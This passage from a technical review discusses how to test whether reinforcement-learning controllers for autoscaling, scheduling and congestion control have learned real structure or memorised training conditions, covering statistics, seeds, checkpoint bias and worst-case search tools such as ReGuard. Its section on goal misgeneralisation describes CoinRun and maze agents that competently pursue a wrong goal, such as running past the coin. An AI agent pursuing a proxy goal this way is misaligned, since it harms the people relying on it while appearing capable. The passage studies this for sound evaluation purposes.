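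Decima could not be checked in the same way. Its published advantage of 21% was over the tuned rule on a real cluster of 25 worker machines. The released code contains only a simulator and simpler rules, with which Khilji and colleagues measured an advantage of 3.0%. Because the comparisons differ, the smaller figure does not refute the larger. The re-tested agent may also have had less training. It received 10,000 epochs, while the original study reports at least 50,000 iterations for all its experiments, though epochs and iterations may not be equivalent.

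## Learned structure or memorised training conditions

A test with a fair comparator and a sensible range of disturbances can show that an agent did well under a shift, but not why. The agent may have learned how the system behaves, or it may have memorised its training conditions and done well because the test happened to suit them. These two kinds of agent would behave differently in some tests, but often not in the one that raised the question.

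### What an agent can memorise

An agent can memorise a particular arrival trace. If it trained on only one recording, in which a short lull came just before the largest spike, it may add replicas at every lull. Testing it on new random arrivals is enough to expose this.

An agent can also memorise a time schedule, such as a rise in demand every morning. The memorised schedule still works on new random arrivals as long as demand rises at the usual hour.

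An agent can instead memorise an operating range, so that its actions suit the loads, job mixes and speeds of change that occurred in training but may be wrong anywhere else. Mao's load balancer is an example, because it kept reserving a server for small jobs after the job mix changed. Its decisions depended on job size, which matters, but the value of the reservation also depended on the mix.

*Learned structure* is easiest to define by behaviour, without guessing what happens inside the network. An agent has learned the structure of a problem to the extent that its actions change in the right direction when the variables that determine the best action change, across the range of those variables. An autoscaler that meets this definition adds replicas when each replica has too much work, whatever the hour and whether the cause is extra requests or failed machines.

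A policy can meet the definition to a degree. One that responds correctly between 30 and 250 requests a minute but stops responding above 250 has learned structure inside that range and nothing useful outside it. The definition also does not depend on where the structure came from, so a policy can meet it because its designers built the structure in.

### A surge at three o'clock

Suppose a service receives 80 requests a minute overnight and 240 from nine o'clock every morning. The autoscaler observes both the request rate and the time, and after training it scales from one replica to three at nine. It could be responding to the time, the request rate or both.

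Training favours policies that use the clock, because a policy that waits for the request rate to rise will be a step late and incur one violation. In the reward that Zhang and colleagues used, the penalty is 1 for a violation but only 0.02 for running two extra replicas one step early. Using the clock is reasonable if demand really does rise at nine, but the agent may use nothing else. A surge in the request rate to 240 at three in the morning, when an agent using only the clock would run one replica, would reveal that.

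| Policy | Surge at nine | Surge at three | No rise at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the clock only | ready in time | overloaded throughout | adds two needless replicas |
| Follows the request rate only | one step late | one step late | stays at one replica |
| Follows both | ready in time | one step late | adds two needless replicas, then may remove them |
| Always runs three replicas | ready in time | ready in time | wastes two replicas, as it does all night |

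The surge at three o'clock distinguishes a policy that follows the clock from one that responds to the request rate, but a constant policy that does neither scores best in that column. The tester also needs results from the quiet hours, when the constant policy's waste is measurable.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents trained on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and rewarded for moving forward. The agents relied heavily on the on-screen scoreboard and timer, whose readings go up as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised performance on the test levels by 10%.

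Zhang and colleagues' agents could not have memorised the time of day at which surges come, because none of their six observations includes the time. An agent with memory could still count the steps since the start of an episode, and this would work just as well for predicting surges if they always came at the same step.

### From success to structure

Claims that an agent generalised often rest on an argument like this:

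1. The agent did well under the shift.
2. An agent that had only memorised its training conditions would not have done well.
3. Therefore the agent learned the structure of the problem.

The first premise is a measurement. The second is usually an assumption, and several of the experiments described earlier contradict it.

An agent that has only memorised its training conditions can still pass a held-out test. One reason is spare capacity. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a fixed count of three replicas should have had almost no violations on any workload, including surges, so an agent that had memorised that number would pass every test. In the caching study, the larger catalogues barely changed the agent's inputs, so a memorised response would still have been right. Tests at values between the training conditions have the same weakness, because a controller that looks up the closest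 training condition and repeats what worked there may do quite well.

When two servers slow to half speed, the simple reactive Kubernetes rule scales to three and then four servers without any information about the fault. A trained agent that does the same has learned some structure, because it responds in the right direction to a variable that matters. But it may have learned nothing beyond the rule's one-line formula, so its success would not be evidence that it can anticipate surges or diagnose faults.

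Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a success is worth:

odds of structure after the test = odds before × P(success | structure) / P(success | memorised)

Suppose learned structure and memorisation are equally likely before the test, and an agent with learned structure would pass with probability 0.9. If a memorising agent would pass with probability 0.1, a pass raises the probability of learned structure from 50% to 90%. If a memorising agent would pass with probability 0.8, a pass raises it only to 53%. The agent's score is the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires an estimate of how well a controller without the structure would do, which a tester can get by running one.

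### From failure to memorisation

Inferring memorisation from failure also requires a doubtful premise, that an agent with learned structure would have succeeded. A good policy can fail because the task is harder or because the agent cannot observe a resource cut. An autoscaler may also respond correctly until it reaches its limit of ten replicas and then have no useful action left. If an agent with learned structure would fail a severe test with probability 0.7 and a memorising agent with probability 0.9, a failure lowers the probability of learned structure only from 50% to 44%.

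Poor training is another cause of poor held-out results, and testers can easily check for it by measuring performance in the training conditions. An agent that has memorised those conditions should do well in them and worse elsewhere. PPO in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark had not mastered even its training workload, so its results do not fit that pattern.

### Structure built into the network

*A Novel Switch-Type Policy Network for Resource Allocation Problems* (Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano, 2025) compares a network that has the relevant structure by design with one that has to learn it, using two queue-control tasks. In the scheduling task, one server chooses which of four queues to serve at each step, and the number of packets it can take from each queue varies at random. In the routing task, one packet arrives per step, and the agent sends it to one of eight servers.

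The structure is a consistency property. A policy is *switch-type* if it would still choose the same queue were that queue longer or its connection better, with nothing else changed. The MaxWeight rule, a standard scheduling method, has this property. It multiplies each queue's length by the number of packets the server could take from it now, and serves the queue with the largest product. For example, it chooses a queue of six packets with a capacity of 2 (product 12) over a queue of ten packets with a capacity of 1 (product 10). If the shorter queue grows to seven packets, its product rises to 14 and MaxWeight still chooses it.

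Wigmore and colleagues built a network that cannot break this pattern. It scores each queue separately with the same function and serves the queue with the highest score. All the function's weights are positive, and its other operations never turn a larger input into a smaller output, so a longer queue cannot get a lower score. This holds for any parameter values, including the random ones at the start of training.

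Each task had 100 generated environments with different average rates, five for training and 95 for testing. An ordinary network was trained with the same PPO algorithm for the same 10 million steps. The table gives average cost relative to a hand-written rule (MaxWeight for scheduling, "join the shortest queue" for routing), so a value below 1 means a lower average cost than the rule's.

| Task and environments | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, without the worst failures | Switch-type network |
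|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 5 training | 6.90 | 0.907 (1 left out) | 0.860 |
| Scheduling, 95 held out | 33.7 | 1.20 (19 left out) | 0.870 |
| Routing, 5 training | 0.571 | 0.571 (none left out) | 0.550 |
| Routing, 95 held out | 1.03 | 0.938 (1 left out) | 0.625 |

The switch-type network transferred much better, and Wigmore and colleagues conclude that the ordinary network overfitted its training environments. The scheduling results only partly support this. In its worst failures, the ordinary network could not keep the queues under control. This happened in 19 of the 95 held-out environments and one of the five training environments, which is 20% of each. In that training environment, the network's cost was about 31 times the rule's. Because these failures were as common in training environments as in held-out ones, the network has a problem other than memorisation, at least in these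 cases.

The routing results are better evidence of overfitting. The two networks performed almost equally in the training environments (0.571 and 0.550) but very differently in the held-out ones (0.938 and 0.625, even with the ordinary network's worst failure excluded).

The switch-type network's success on 95 unseen environments is strong evidence that its policy has useful structure, but it is little evidence of what the network learned in training. In a separate experiment on single routing environments, the network performed well before training and improved only slightly afterwards, so its designers probably built in most of that structure.

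The study has other limits as evidence about surges. The held-out environments came from the same random generator as the training ones, so they are new draws, not a shift to heavier demand. The agent was given the average service rates and, in scheduling, the arrival rates, which a live controller would have to estimate. Each architecture had only one trained policy per task, so an unlucky training run could explain some of the ordinary network's failures.

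### A robot policy that works like a lookup table

The clearest evidence of memorisation in a trained controller comes from robotics. A *diffusion policy* is a network that starts from random numbers and refines them, step by step, into a sequence of movements. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained one to grasp a cup by imitating 30 human demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place. They then asked whether the policy produced new movements or repeated old ones, and measured this with a similarity score:

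S = 1 − (distance from the new sequence to the closest demonstration) / (distance between the two closest demonstrations)

Suppose the two closest demonstrations are on average 10 centimetres apart. A new sequence halfway between them scores 0.5, and one that stays within 2 millimetres of the closest demonstration scores 0.98.

Scores were close to 1 almost everywhere. When the cup was between trained positions, the robot repeated one of the neighbouring movements instead of blending them. When He and colleagues replaced a camera image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the robot still carried out one of the demonstrated sequences.

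He et al. then built an explicit lookup table. It converts the current camera images into a short list of numbers, finds the most similar stored moment and replays the movements that followed it. The table took about 9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. Both controllers completed every grasp with the cup in the trained positions, so good performance there did not require anything beyond recall.

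This finding doesn't apply directly to an autoscaler trained by reinforcement learning. Thirty demonstrations are very little data for such a large network, and He and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour would persist with more. Imitation also trains the network only on what a competent person did, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent tries bad actions too and receives a reward for each. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares the two approaches on unseen scenes to explain why reinforcement learning generalises better. It uses PPO partly because earlier work had brought PPO close to perfect scores in unseen environments on the same task, after 2.5 billion training steps. That is 50,000 times as many steps as Zhang and colleagues gave their autoscalers, so those scores give little reason to expect a lightly trained agent to generalise as well.

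The similarity score would also be useless for an autoscaler with five possible actions, because every action it takes is one it took in training. The tester needs to know which observations lead to which action.

### Habits the agent creates for itself

Reinforcement learning can lead to memorisation in its own way, because an agent that settles into a routine narrows the experience it learns from. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call the result *policy confounding*. In one of their mazes, a green or purple signal at the entrance indicates which of two exits gives the reward. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it. After it has learned the best routes, it always takes one path for green and another for purple, so it can choose the right exit from its position alone and forget the signal without losing any reward.

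To test whether an agent had memorised its training conditions, Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice to the maze that slides the agent from one path to the other. PPO's return with the ice rose early in training, then fell as the policy settled. The ice forces the agent onto routes that were possible in the original maze, so the agent fails on a different route through a familiar environment.

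DQN, which also learns from stored past experience, had no such decline with 100,000 stored steps but did with 10,000. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to fetch a key. These are small teaching examples, and Suau and colleagues make no claim about how common the problem is in realistic systems. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, lists five studies from 2018 to 2024 that report evidence of it.

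The rise and fall suggests a check for autoscalers that takes little extra work. A tester can save the policy at several points during training and run each version under the shift. If performance under the shift peaks and then declines while the training score holds steady, the agent has probably begun to rely on its own routine. A single test at the end of training would not show that decline.

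### Competent behaviour with the wrong goal

Some agents fit neither category because they learn a good deal about how their environment works but use that knowledge to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over pits, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

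Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation* and contrast it with *capability failure*, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. In their small grid example, a policy that has memorised one route behaves randomly when its starting point changes, while another reliably walks to where the goal used to be. They computed the probability that each path came from pursuing some goal rather than from an arbitrary policy. It was above 99.9% for the second policy and about 7% for the memorised route. This calculation is impractical in large environments, but researchers can still ask informally whether some simple goal would explain the agent's behaviour.

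An agent's behaviour may be consistent with more than one goal. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent would behave the same way whether its goal was to go right or to reach the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, which rules out the wall as its destination.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that an agent trained in the original way collected the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of *CoinRun* levels, just slightly more than the 55.50% for a controller that only moved and jumped to the right, without looking at the screen. They think the difference may come from avoiding hazards. Their method reached 71.70%, but this is not a zero-shot result, because the agent explored the test levels and trained further on them, using a reward it had estimated itself. A person also chose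 the correct reward from two candidates.

Varied training helps, although the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues built three maze tasks and varied the share of levels in which the true goal and the wrong one called for different behaviour. With ordinary random sampling of levels, two of the tasks needed about 10% of levels to be of this kind, and the third needed about 1%.

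They also prove that a small share may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels separates the two goals. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and is optimal on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average return, and ε is at least α, it can end with this policy. For example, an autoscaler that faced memory shortages in 1% of its training episodes could ignore them and still come within 0.01 of the best average return.

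Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also trained on levels chosen for high regret, where the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable return. This usually helped. When the method could both modify levels and compute the best return exactly, agents generalised well even if only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. When it had to estimate the best return, it did worse than random sampling in the most complex task. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) instead studies whether a CoinRun agent can avoid the problem by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

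### A memory shortage

The same thing could happen to an autoscaler. In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, processor use and latency both depend on the number of requests per replica. Apart from any random noise, 70% processor use always corresponds to a latency of about 122 milliseconds, well under the 500-millisecond limit. A hypothetical agent that learned to keep processor use near 70% would therefore avoid violations, and training would not penalise it for ignoring latency.

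Suppose the service has three replicas and 240 requests a minute, and a software update makes each open request take more memory. The machines run out of memory and start moving data to disk. Their processors spend much of their time waiting, so utilisation falls from 61% to 40% while latency rises to 900 milliseconds. More replicas would help, because each would hold fewer open requests.

| What the agent's actions follow | Response | Result |
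|---|---|---|
| Latency | adds replicas | latency recovers |
| Request rate | keeps three replicas | latency stays at 900 ms |
| Processor use, with a 70% target | removes a replica | two replicas at about 60%, and latency gets worse |

The third agent keeps processor use reasonably close to its target throughout but does great harm. If demand changes and the agent adjusts the replica count to bring utilisation back towards 70%, this is the equivalent of running past the coin. If the count changes erratically, this is a capability failure. We could not distinguish the two from the number of violations alone.

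The reward function is correct here. The agent gets −1.02 per step with two replicas and a violation, but would get −0.05 with five replicas and no violation. Goal misgeneralisation in this sense means scoring poorly on a correct reward. The Rossi autoscaler's constant reconfigurations were a different problem, because its cost function put almost no weight on them.

### Tests that separate the explanations

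*Time-shifted traces* test whether an agent has memorised a schedule. The tester moves a recorded day six hours earlier, so that the nine o'clock surge arrives at three in the morning, and compares the replica count hour by hour. But the order of events stays the same, so an agent that memorised the lull before the surge would still pass. The tester would also catch that agent by drawing new arrivals at the same average rates, or by cutting the recording into blocks and rearranging them.

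*Broken correlations* separate variables that always moved together in training. The memory shortage separates processor use from latency, and a replica failure at constant demand separates demand from replica count. A quicker version falsifies one input, such as setting the agent's clock reading to nine o'clock when it is three. Any change in its actions must then come from the clock reading. But a falsified input can create a combination that never occurs in reality, such as zero requests with saturated processors, and a network's response to it may mean very little. Changing the system itself is better where possible.

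Putting an agent in *equal states with different histories* tests for the kind of habit Suau and colleagues describe. A service can arrive at 240 requests a minute with one replica because demand tripled, or because two of its three replicas failed. If the failed replicas can be replaced at once, the same action is best in both cases. A network without memory must choose the same action when all its inputs match, so the test can only check whether that action is right. A network with memory may have good reason to choose different actions. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two environments can look identical at some point but require incompatible actions there, any policy that is nearly optimal in both must carry different information in memory. For example, an autoscaler with a record of being refused a fifth replica has good reason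 to act differently from one that never requested it. The test is fair only if the histories contain nothing that bears on the decision.

*Simple controls* quantify the doubtful premise about what a memorising agent would have done. A constant controller holds a fixed number of replicas, chosen on the training workload. A schedule controller repeats the average replica count for each hour of the training days. A lookup controller stores observations and actions from the end of training and, during the test, repeats the action from the closest stored observation. If any of them does about as well as the agent under the shift, the agent's success is poor evidence of learned structure. The lookup controller's results depend on how the tester scales the inputs when measuring closeness. With bad scaling, it will fail for reasons unrelated to the shift and make the agent look better than it is.

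*Maps of actions over states* show directly which actions the policy chooses. For an autoscaler, the tester can vary request rates from 10 to 400 in steps of 10 and replica counts from one to ten, fill in the other inputs from the simulator's formulas, and record the chosen action in each of the 400 cells. With everything else equal, more requests should not lead the agent to remove replicas. Isolated cells that break this pattern suggest gaps in what the agent learned, while a sensible pattern that ends abruptly at 250 requests suggests a memorised range.

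In small problems, the tester can compare the agent's map with an optimal or nearly optimal policy. Wigmore and colleagues computed a nearly optimal policy for two queues with up to 20 packets each. When the connections are equal, the policy serves the longer queue, so the boundary between the two actions is a straight diagonal. When one connection is better, the boundary bends. A trained agent whose map had a straight boundary in both cases would be responding to queue length but not to capacity, and a test with only equal connections would not reveal this.

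Mapping a policy's results instead of its actions can show where it succeeds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese that the agent was meant to find at 122 positions in one maze and plotted the agent's return for each. Agents that had trained on more levels with the cheese away from its usual corner succeeded over a larger part of the maze. Each map covers only one of the eight training seeds, so another agent trained the same way might succeed in a different part of the maze.

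## From a few tested shifts to claims about untested ones

One agent's test score, or a map of the conditions in which it succeeds, may not hold for another agent trained the same way. An operator usually wants to know how agents trained a given way will cope with surges in general, but a tester has results for only a few agents in a few surges. Each result also depends on which arrivals happened to occur during the test. Training seeds, test episodes and the choice of shifts all add uncertainty, and sampling more of one does little to reduce the uncertainty from the others.

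### Seeds, episodes and shifts

Suppose a tester trains S agents with different seeds and runs each one for N episodes in each of M shifts. If seeds and shifts are random draws and their effects simply add up, the variance of the overall average is

σ_seed² / S + σ_shift² / M + σ_episode² / (S × M × N)

where each σ is the standard deviation from that source. Extra episodes shrink only the last term.

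Suppose agents differ with a standard deviation of 6 violations, episodes differ with a standard deviation of 10, and the tester cares about one particular surge, so the middle term drops out. Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of √(36 + 0.1), or 6.0. Testing five agents for 200 episodes each uses the same number of episodes and gives √(7.2 + 0.1), or 2.7. The thousand episodes measure the single agent's average to within about 0.3, but they give no information about how far the next trained agent's average will be from it, because estimating how much agents differ requires at least two agents.

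*WATERFALL* (2026), a method for designing reward functions automatically, applies this distinction. It runs up to 1,000 test episodes per seed, which keeps the standard error of a success rate below 1.6 percentage points, but still trains five or ten seeds per environment because individual seeds can be unusually strong or weak. Using too few episodes also makes results less reliable. *IMP-MARL* (2023), a benchmark for planning infrastructure maintenance, repeatedly tested one trained set of networks and found differences of up to 10% when each test had only 100 episodes.

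The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. For two methods with the same spread σ between seeds, the usual formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

seeds per method, where Δ is the true difference. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, a gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method and a gain of 2 points about 100. Both figures fit a spread of about 5 points.

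The same calculation applies to Zhang and colleagues' autoscaling benchmark, where PPO had 13.7 ± 5.6 violations on bursty traffic and SAC had 8.1 ± 7.5. If those averages and spreads were exactly right, detecting the difference reliably would take about 22 seeds per algorithm, but the benchmark used five.

Published advice on how many seeds to use varies widely. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, recommends at least five and found that 38 of 66 papers did not discuss multiple training runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers five too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and finds that even 30 can be too few when results are heavily skewed. *Position* (2024) reports that reliably identifying the best algorithm in a benchmark can take hundreds or thousands of seeds. These recommendations are partly compatible, because detecting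 a large gap between an agent and a rule takes far fewer seeds than ranking several similar algorithms.

Testing only a few training seeds can miss rare bad runs. Wu (2024), in *Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of DQN on a small navigation task, where about 5% of training runs end badly. Five seeds would include no such runs 77% of the time, and 30 seeds would include none 21% of the time. A small sample can also look more precise than a large one. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence intervals on two tasks were wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three happened to give similar results.

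Wu recommends the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of runs, as a measure of typical performance. It suits that purpose, but it would discard the one autoscaler in 20 that collapses in a surge, so a tester who cares about robustness should report the result for every seed.

The choice of shifts gets the least attention, although it can overturn a ranking. Wu reports a comparison of six traffic-signal methods in which a fixed timetable came fifth on a standard benchmark but first on junctions from Salt Lake City, while IPPO fell from fourth to last. The city's 345 junctions had 164 different configurations, far more than a benchmark with a few junctions can include. The comparison ranks methods and may not have tested frozen policies, but either way, running more seeds or episodes on the benchmark could not have revealed the reversal.

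### Replaying the same arrivals

Luck with arrivals matters less if both controllers face the same ones. Let A and B be the costs of two controllers in an episode, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and correlation ρ. Then

variance of (A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

When each controller is tested on separate arrivals, the correlation ρ between their results is zero. If each controller's results have a standard deviation of 10, the difference has a standard deviation of 14.1, and the tester needs 200 episodes per controller for a standard error of 1. When the controllers share arrivals, an episode full of large jobs worsens both results. If the correlation is then 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 4.5, and 20 episodes per controller are enough.

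This works only if the arrivals are identical. Many simulators use one stream of random numbers for everything, so a controller that triggers one extra random event changes every later arrival. Giving the arrivals their own stream prevents this. Hè and colleagues had a harder version of the problem because they run real networking software in an emulator. They apply each change of bandwidth, delay or loss to every controller's copy of the link at the same moment, check the settings that each copy reports, and abandon the step if the copies no longer match.

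Pairing doesn't account for differences between training runs. Replaying the same surge for one PPO agent and one rule-based controller compares those two controllers precisely, but a PPO agent from another training run may behave differently.

### No failures in 30 runs

If an agent completes 30 independent test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. This is because an agent with failure rate p passes all 30 runs with probability (1 − p)^30, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. With more runs, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995.

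Correlated runs provide less evidence than independent ones. If five agents each survive six surges, the tester has 30 successes but only five training runs. If failure depends entirely on the training seed, the upper limit on the share of bad agents is 45%, rather than the 10% that 30 independent successes would give.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Dynamic Resource Allocation via Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, trained a controller that sets processor frequencies on a 5G network server. The server drops packets if the frequency is too low and wastes power if it is too high. After training on 25 artificial traffic patterns, the controller dropped no packets on two unseen three-hour traces and used at least 14.5% less power than fixed settings. The saving makes it unlikely that the controller simply ran at full speed. But if each trace counts as one run, two successes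 are compatible with failure on up to 78% of similar traces. Counting all 21,600 seconds as separate runs would lower that limit to 0.014%, which is far too optimistic because traffic in one second closely resembles traffic in the next.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the runs were drawn from. Suppose 1% of days bring a kind of surge that the agent always fails to handle. Thirty randomly chosen days have a 74% chance of including no such surge. The 10% limit is still correct in that case, since the agent fails on 1% of days. But if a new customer makes these surges occur on 20% of days, the failure rate rises to 20% and the limit no longer applies.

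### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training programs usually save copies of the policy, called *checkpoints*, at intervals. Suppose a tester has 20 checkpoints that each have an 80% chance of surviving a held-out surge, and runs each for 100 episodes. The standard error of each score is 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 80%, or about 87.5%. The checkpoint with that score is no better than the others and would score about 80% on new episodes.

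The inflation is 1.16 standard deviations among five checkpoints and 2.51 among 100. Errors are often correlated, since checkpoints tested on the same arrivals share some random variation. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation. Lengthening the test to 1,000 episodes per checkpoint also reduces the inflation, from 7.5 points to 2.4. Wu uses this maximisation bias to explain why published results from a handful of runs tend to overstate typical performance.

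However much a team tests, it can still fit its design to the test. Suppose a team holds out a surge to 300 requests a minute for the simulated autoscaler. It changes a reward weight, trains an agent, runs the surge, and keeps the change if violations fall. After 40 rounds, the agent always runs at least three replicas, which is just enough. No agent trained on the surge, but the team used it as feedback, as a training algorithm uses reward, so it has become a training condition. A surge to 450 would put 150 requests a minute on each of the three replicas, and each would then need 110% of a processor by the simulator's formula.

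The remedy is to tune on one group of shifts, leave another untouched until the design is final, and count how often the team looks at the results. In Wang and colleagues' study, for example, the two three-hour traces may not have been fully unseen. Their controller has a fallback table of safe frequencies, and they set its thresholds from domain knowledge and "empirical performance", which may have included performance on those traces.

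### Searching for the worst case

A random test can easily miss a rare failure. If an agent fails in 0.2% of conditions, 30 random runs have only a 6% chance of including a failure. ReGuard, built by Hè and colleagues at Princeton, searches directly for feasible network conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several reference policies.

Let a scenario e be a sequence of network conditions, such as a link's bandwidth, packet loss and delay at each step, and let J(π, e) be the expected total reward of policy π in that scenario. ReGuard tries to maximise the measured regret

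R̂(e) = J(best reference, e) − J(π, e)

over a set E of scenarios that the operator considers feasible. The operator might cap packet loss at 0.01%, for example, or limit how fast capacity can change.

A separate reinforcement-learning agent does the search. At each step it observes the state of the system under the controller, chooses the next network condition, and receives as its reward the performance gap between the controller and the reference. Cutting the link entirely should bring little reward, because the reference would fail too. Because the agent changes the network rather than the controller's readings, it avoids impossible inputs such as near-full throughput alongside severe, lasting packet loss.

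Any gap it finds is a lower bound on the controller's worst-case regret. If Sage, the learned congestion controller, scores 60 points below BBR, one of its references, in one feasible scenario, its worst-case regret is at least 60, however poorly the search worked. An upper limit needs two further quantities. Let ε be the amount by which the search falls short of the largest measurable gap, and let δ be the amount by which the chosen reference falls short of the best policy in the reference class, in the true worst scenario e\*. If ẽ is the scenario that the search returns and R is regret against the best policy in that class, then

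R(ẽ) ≥ R(e\*) − ε − δ

The proof has three steps. The reference cannot beat the best policy in its class, so R(ẽ) is at least R̂(ẽ). The search comes within ε of the largest measurable gap, so R̂(ẽ) is at least R̂(e\*) − ε. Finally, R̂(e\*) is at least R(e\*) − δ. If the measured gap is 60, ε = 10 and δ = 5, the worst case, R(e\*), is between 60 and 75.

Hè and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a small ε, because the search is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that may train badly. Without a value for ε, only the lower bound is usable. Noise inflates the measured gaps behind that bound because the search favours scenarios with large ones, just as choosing among 20 checkpoints inflates results. Replaying the chosen scenario with fresh randomness would remove the inflation.

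### What ReGuard found

Hè and colleagues report performance losses of 43% to 64% across three controllers. Besides Sage, they tested Pensieve, which chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video, and Park, which assigns jobs to servers. The table gives the average gap between each controller and its reference.

| Controller | Ordinary traces | Best alternative search | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
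| Sage | 1.7% | 40.7% (random) | 63.8% |
| Park | 0.3% | 7.1% (an earlier adversarial method) | 43.5% |
| Pensieve, logarithmic scale | 1.09 | 4.00 (random) | 4.84 |

The two ends of the published range come from Sage and Park, and the detailed results show Pensieve's gap only on a logarithmic scale. The percentages for Sage and Park probably measure different things. Park's largest gap is 204%, which is too large to be the share of achievable performance lost, so its figures are presumably extra completion time relative to the reference.

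Random testing had already exposed a large gap for Sage, so its weakness is not confined to a few carefully constructed scenarios. How much the search adds also depends on how the gap is normalised. An earlier version of the paper used a different normalisation, and Sage's gap was 0.288 on ReGuard's scenarios and 0.302 on those from Genet, the curriculum method.

Sage had 94% less throughput than BBR in the scenario that combined high bandwidth with intermittent packet loss. BBR kept sending at close to the link's capacity, while Sage slowed down sharply in response to the losses. In a detailed trace with sudden drops in bandwidth, Sage cut the number of packets it allows in transit from 261 to 11 and took 9 seconds to get back to half its earlier level, compared with 50 milliseconds for BBR.

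Park failed because it sent most jobs to one slow server when bursts of large jobs preceded a stream of small ones. Over all of ReGuard's scenarios, that server received 76% of the jobs, even though at least one fast server was idle at 98% of decisions. Under ordinary workloads, it received 6%. A rule that picks the server with the earliest expected completion sent 81% of jobs to the fast servers, so the cluster had spare capacity.

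Pensieve's result is less convincing. Its reference is a planner that is given the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video in advance, which no real controller has. In the most extreme mismatch, Pensieve chose video at 4,300 kilobits a second and the planner chose 300, on a link that carried 1 kilobit a second. One second of video would take about 72 minutes to download at the higher quality and 5 minutes at the lower, so both are unwatchable. But the reward subtracts 4.3 points for each second of stalling, so the planner loses roughly 1,300 points per second of video and Pensieve 18,500. Regret is supposed to stay small when every policy fails, but here it is large because the stalling penalty has no limit.

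Hand-written controllers also perform poorly under some conditions, so a large gap does not show that learning made a controller fragile. *AdvNet* (2026), another search tool, tested 17 congestion controllers from the Linux kernel and found conditions that exposed poor performance in 448 of 544 scenarios. To decide whether Sage is more fragile than BBR, a tester would have to run the same search against BBR, with Sage among the references.

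ReGuard also repairs the controllers it tests. It compares each controller's actions with the reference's in the scenarios it found and turns the differences into short rules. One of Sage's rules makes it send faster when losses are low but its rate is still close to the minimum. After three rounds of searching and repairing, the average gap the search could find for Sage fell from 63.8% to 3.8%. Retraining did worse. In the earlier version's normalised scores, fine-tuning Sage on scenarios from every search method halved its gap on ReGuard's scenarios, from 0.288 to 0.141, but raised its gap on ordinary traces from 0.009 to 0.136.

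Each round runs a new search against the repaired controller, which is a much better check than replaying the scenarios that produced the rules. This search method no longer finds large failures, but a different one might, so 3.8% is again a lower bound on the worst-case gap. The evidence is therefore a little weaker than Hè and colleagues' conclusion that the repair shrinks the gap itself.

### Sampling compared with search

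Random sampling and worst-case search answer different questions.

| | Random sampling | Worst-case search |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | typical performance and how often failures occur | the size of the worst failure found |
| Depends on | a distribution that resembles real use | a sensible set of feasible conditions and good references |
| If it finds no failure | the failure rate is probably below a limit | this search did not find one |

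ReGuard's search selects for bad scenarios, so an operator should not expect the average gap of 63.8% across them in practice. To estimate the expected loss, the operator could check how often similar conditions occur in recorded traffic. If conditions that cut Sage's throughput by 94% occur 0.1% of the time, average throughput falls by only 0.09%, but users have an almost unusable connection for about 86 seconds a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the operator.

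Neither method proves that failures are absent. Sampling cannot rule out a nonzero failure rate, and a search can miss an isolated failure if nearby scenarios show no sign of it. A proof would require a formal model of the controller and everything it interacts with. Hè and colleagues consider this intractable for Sage, whose behaviour depends on a neural network, the Linux kernel and the changing link.

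### Realistic conditions and missing ones

How realistic a scenario found by search needs to be depends on its use. An improbable scenario can still expose a fault that matters elsewhere. One such scenario from AdvNet led to the discovery of a rare Linux kernel bug that makes a connection stop sending. But a claim about risk in service requires conditions that the service could plausibly encounter.

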